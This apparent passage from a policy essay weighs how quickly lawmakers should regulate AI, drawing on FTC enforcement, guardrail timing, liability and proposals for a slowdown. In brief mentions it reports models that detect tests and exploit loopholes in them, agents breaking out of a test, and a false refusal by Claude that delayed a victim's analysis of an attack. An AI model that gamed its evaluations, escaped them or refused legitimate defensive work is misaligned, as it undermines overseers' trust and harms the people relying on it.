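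Lawmakers have been slow to regulate chatbots, but it is less clear that they had to be. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act but only about eight months to amend it, when industry wanted a delay and the public was angry about Grok. This suggests that some of the lag reflects lawmakers' priorities, and that scandal or lobbying can shorten it.

The "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long for proof, is a similar worry about AI. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues say it arises because AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Waiting can hurt people even if the technology remains easy to control.

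The premise about evidence is well supported. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. They also find that harms from AI-made scams and intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common they are is limited.

Some of the missing evidence, however, is already in the companies' own records. OpenAI, for example, could publish how often its guardrails fail in long conversations. A law that makes companies report failures is therefore fairly safe to pass early, because it gives regulators the data they need to write later rules without committing them to a theory of which guardrail works. Its main weakness is that companies can't report failures they haven't noticed.

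### Is existing law enough?

One reply is that the lag is partly an illusion, because AI companies were always subject to the law. Fraud, negligence and misuse of personal data were illegal before ChatGPT. General laws also have an advantage over specific ones, since they apply to products nobody had imagined when legislators wrote them.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in early September 2026 that there were easily enough laws to govern AI, according to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*. News of his agency's investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers came on 30 September, a day after the White House accord on self-regulation (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The investigation rests on the FTC Act's general ban on unfair or deceptive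 practices. ChannelNews reports that the agency was preparing demands that would force company leaders to hand over documents and testify about the dangers of their products.

The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout argues that new rules could leave the public less protected. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she writes that AI companies have announced that they are building "illegally dangerous products" and then asked for a regulator that deals only with AI, a federal override of state laws, and immunity from laws against collusion. If she is right about their aims, an AI law could replace strong general duties with weaker ones specific to AI.

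But a general law does little unless somebody enforces it. FTC commissioner Holyoak (2025) urged the agency to be "circumspect when policing AI" and to concentrate on fraud. Ferguson told lawmakers that the agency would act only after problems occurred, according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*. Acting only after problems occur is a reasonable approach to misleading advertisements, but a bad one for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

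The agency has also read its powers narrowly. In August 2026 Ferguson said it had focused on companies whose products don't do what the marketing promises, as Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports. An FTC policy proposal from July concerns what companies promise about their chatbots more than each answer the chatbots give, according to Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’*. Under that approach, a company that promises little faces little risk of FTC action over a jailbreak. The new investigation may go further, but an unnamed senior official said that the agency wasn't telling the companies to stop.

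### When an early rule is wrong

Ferguson also thinks early rules are likely to be bad. The Record quotes him saying of regulators that "by the time they even figure out what's going on, it will have changed".

Bad rules can last for decades. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, a provision called the Delaney Clause. Scientists then believed that carcinogens were rare. They later learned that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but the courts wouldn't let regulators exempt trivial risks. Congress didn't loosen the rule until 1996. The same thing could happen quickly with AI. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, for example, had no category for general-purpose models.

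How much this matters depends on how fast lawmakers can correct a mistake. Suppose a proposed rule has an even chance of being right. If it is right, it prevents ten serious injuries a month. If it is wrong, it does as much harm as four such injuries a month, perhaps by keeping a useful medical tool off the market. Waiting a year would settle the question. Acting now then saves 120 injuries if the rule is right and costs 4 for every month a wrong rule survives. The expected gain and loss are equal when

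0.5 × 120 = 0.5 × 4 × T

which makes T 30 months. If lawmakers can repeal a bad rule within 30 months, they should act now. If it would last 38 years, like the Delaney Clause, they should wait for the evidence.

Lawmakers can shorten the life of a bad rule by giving it an expiry date or requiring a review. California officials, for example, had to review the state's 1990 mandate for zero-emission cars every two years. The reviews led to repeated delays and gave carmakers a reason to hold out for more, but they also let the state adjust the mandate to what engineers could build. Expiry dates and required reviews apply Collingridge's advice about corrigibility to the law instead of the technology.

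### Rules that protect large companies

Competitors and antitrust officials worry that the biggest AI companies want regulation because they can afford it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development and asked the government to let rival companies coordinate on safety. The next week FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who said he was speaking for himself, warned that companies were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. Earlier, as a commissioner, Ferguson had said that hasty regulation would "further entrench Big Tech incumbents" (PYMNTS, *Andrew Ferguson's FTC Leadership Likely to Shape Big Tech and AI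 Regulation*).

The Townhall opinion article *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) argues that each rule creates fixed costs that large companies can absorb but "three guys in a garage cannot". If audits and lawyers cost $5 million a year, they would take 0.01% of a company's $50 billion revenue, but half the revenue of a company that brings in $10 million.

The best reply is to exempt small companies. The EU's strictest duties on general-purpose models and California's SB 53 already apply only to the most capable models or the largest developers. A tiny startup can't pay to train such a model, and a company that can will probably find the audit cheap by comparison. This reply may weaken over time, though. Ferguson told his August audience that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. If it keeps falling, a threshold based on computing power will start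 to cover smaller companies unless regulators raise it.

A rule can also be good even if a company wants it for selfish reasons. Another opinion article, Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026), observes that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all backed a slower pace and would all gain if newcomers had to bear the cost. That is a good reason to read their proposals closely, but it doesn't tell us whether an unregulated newcomer's model would be safe.

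### How slowly does AI spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that safety is not a property of the model, also think society has more time than the pace of new models suggests. After a better model is invented, someone has to turn it into products, and then hospitals, banks and offices have to reorganize their work around those products, which takes years or decades. Much of AI's effect on society comes only in that last stage, so institutions can watch and adapt as they did with earlier technologies.

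The argument works well for AI in surgery or bank lending, where organizations are cautious and existing rules slow them down further, but less well for chatbots. Bengio and colleagues report that people adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and that at least 700 million people use leading systems every week, though adoption is probably still below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A teenager can confide in a chatbot without a hospital approving it first, and a criminal who needs its help only once can get it without any organization changing how it works.

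So slow diffusion gives lawmakers time to regulate AI in hiring or medicine, and much less time to deal with companion chatbots or cyberattacks.

Stopping dangerous AI abilities from spreading at all would take a very large effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares this to controlling nuclear weapons, which has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Even so, inspectors had an advantage, because a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

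### Buying time for defences

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes a more modest aim. She notes that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. An ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster may run on a powerful laptop a couple of years later. Regulators who track the most advanced models can therefore concentrate on a few huge clusters, but keeping one fixed ability from everyone, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, would require them to watch more and more people.

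Toner therefore calls the time before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", in which society can prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, that could mean helping power and water companies rework their security. For pandemics, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had argued more broadly for reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread, partly because restricting access gets harder as the number of developers grows.

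On this view, a guardrail only has to hold until the defences are ready or attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute has taken up the idea. It found that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which suggests how short the buffer can be.

As a rough model, the time defenders have is

time = L + min(G, C)

L is how much warning defenders get that the ability is coming, G is how long the closed model's guardrails keep it from most attackers, and C is how long open-weight models take to catch up. Suppose L is three months and C is six months. If the guardrails hold for two months, defenders get five months in total. If they hold for six months, defenders get nine. Defenders still get nine if the guardrails hold for five years, because attackers can use the open model after six months.

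If hospitals need a year to fix their software, nine months is too short, and stronger guardrails on the closed model won't help. Somebody has to forecast the ability earlier, speed up the repairs or persuade developers to delay open releases. Toner favours better forecasts and limited delays. She thinks the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens has already begun, because companies' tests had shown clear warning signs.

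G also depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose someone publishes a working jailbreak every 60 days and the developer takes 5 days to fix each one. A hacker who needs the model's help every day for months would have it on only one day in twelve, but someone who wants to copy out a set of instructions needs only one of those days. The hours that the Institute's experts spend finding a jailbreak are a separate measure. Seven hours barely delays an expert, but everyone less skilled may have to wait until somebody publishes the result.

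Guardrails can also delay defenders. Townhall claims that when Hugging Face tried to use Claude to analyse the July 2026 attack, Claude refused, so the company turned to a Chinese model. Townhall blames the kind of rules Anthropic now wants, which is unfair because no law made Claude refuse. But if the account is accurate, a false refusal delayed the victim's analysis of the attack when it was most urgent.

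Toner accepts that the strategy could fail, because the buffer may be too short or several threats may arrive at once. She is much less confident about AI systems that act dangerously without anyone misusing them, because society has little experience of adapting to that. If a developer doesn't anticipate that its agents will break out of a test, outsiders have no buffer.

### Proposals to shorten the lag

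The most direct proposal is to require approval before release. According to Shrivastava's *Speed to safety*, Amodei wants to regulate the most advanced models like aircraft, with technical tests and audits, and to block or reverse a release if a model fails. Companies would have to show that a model is safe before the public uses it, so regulators would not have to show afterwards that it is dangerous. Critics who fear that regulation will protect incumbents oppose this most strongly, because a newcomer without approval can't sell anything.

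The comparison with aircraft also works only if regulators know how to test the product. Engineers can test a wing by bending it until it breaks, but AI models can increasingly detect tests and may behave differently during them. Approval at release would also have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because one of the models that attacked it had not been released.

The law could require safety cases, as OpenAI has required of itself, instead of a fixed list of tests. The regulator would decide whether a developer's argument that its system is safe holds, and the law could stay the same as models change. But the developer chooses the evidence, so the regulator needs people who know enough to find its weaknesses, and the companies being regulated are trying to hire the same people. As with licensing, another objection is the cost to small developers.

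Outside auditors could supply some of that expertise. The White House accord already calls for one at each company, but no court can enforce it. A law could require these auditors and give them a right to see internal records. Townhall objects that Anthropic could afford to fund "activist auditors". The phrase is loaded, but an auditor that depends on the company for work or access does have a conflict of interest. ChannelNews reports that the FTC's inquiry includes METR, which AI companies have engaged to investigate their safety incidents. If a public body paid auditors from a levy on the whole industry, they would depend less on the companies they audit.

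Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies. This could do more about short testing times than a new deadline would, since the evaluators could follow a model through training instead of getting it a week before launch. They could also see how a company uses models it hasn't released. A company can invite evaluators without waiting for a law, but it can also stop inviting them, as Anthropic showed when it left the UK's Institute out of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. Evaluators who work in a company's offices every day may also come to share its views.

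A law can also stay current by referring to a standard that experts can update. The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images does this by requiring safeguards that match the state of the art. But somebody still has to write the standards, and the EU cited delays in writing them as a reason for postponing its duties for high-risk AI systems. Smaller companies may also object if engineers from the largest ones do most of the writing.

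Liability doesn't require legislators to predict harms, because a court examines a particular product after it has allegedly hurt someone. But lawsuits are slow, and a year after the Raines sued OpenAI, the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. The threat of a lawsuit can still change what a company does before anyone wins one. Townhall says that large AI companies want a shield from liability, and Teachout's complaint about overriding state laws suggests the same.

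The threat of liability is weakest for the worst disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 billion releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. It has little reason to spend $10 million on a guardrail that would remove the risk, even though the guardrail would be worth that much to everyone else. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap if insurers knew how to price the risk.

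Unlike the earlier proposals, which try to speed up oversight, the last one would slow AI development. Both the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's September essay proposed an agreed slowdown. Amodei said that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver to hold certain conversations about safety. In the hospital example, a six-month pause before the new ability arrived would give defenders 15 months instead of nine, enough to finish the repairs. This works only if nobody outside the agreement develops the ability during the pause.

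The waiver may be unnecessary. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one because OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Several antitrust experts pointed out that US authorities already allow companies to share information about cybersecurity. An agreement to release products more slowly is legally riskier, since it could harm customers even if the companies meant well.

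Ferguson has cited near-weekly model releases as evidence of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast. They are evidence of that for customers who want better and cheaper models, but the same schedule leaves less time for safety testing. An official who judges the market only by how fast new products appear will therefore count some releases with rushed testing as successes.

President Trump's objection is about China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, as quoted in Townhall's *Scott Jennings Calls the AI Panic Will Give China the Advantage* (2026). Jennings, a conservative commentator, agrees, and wrongly says that China is racing ahead "with zero regulation". China had binding rules on AI-made content before the EU or any American state had a law on chatbots. But those rules govern what reaches the public and exempt research systems that the public can't use, so they give little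 assurance that Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did. A slowdown that included China would need a way for each side to check that the other was complying. Toner is open to using features built into AI chips for this, though she says they need much more technical work.
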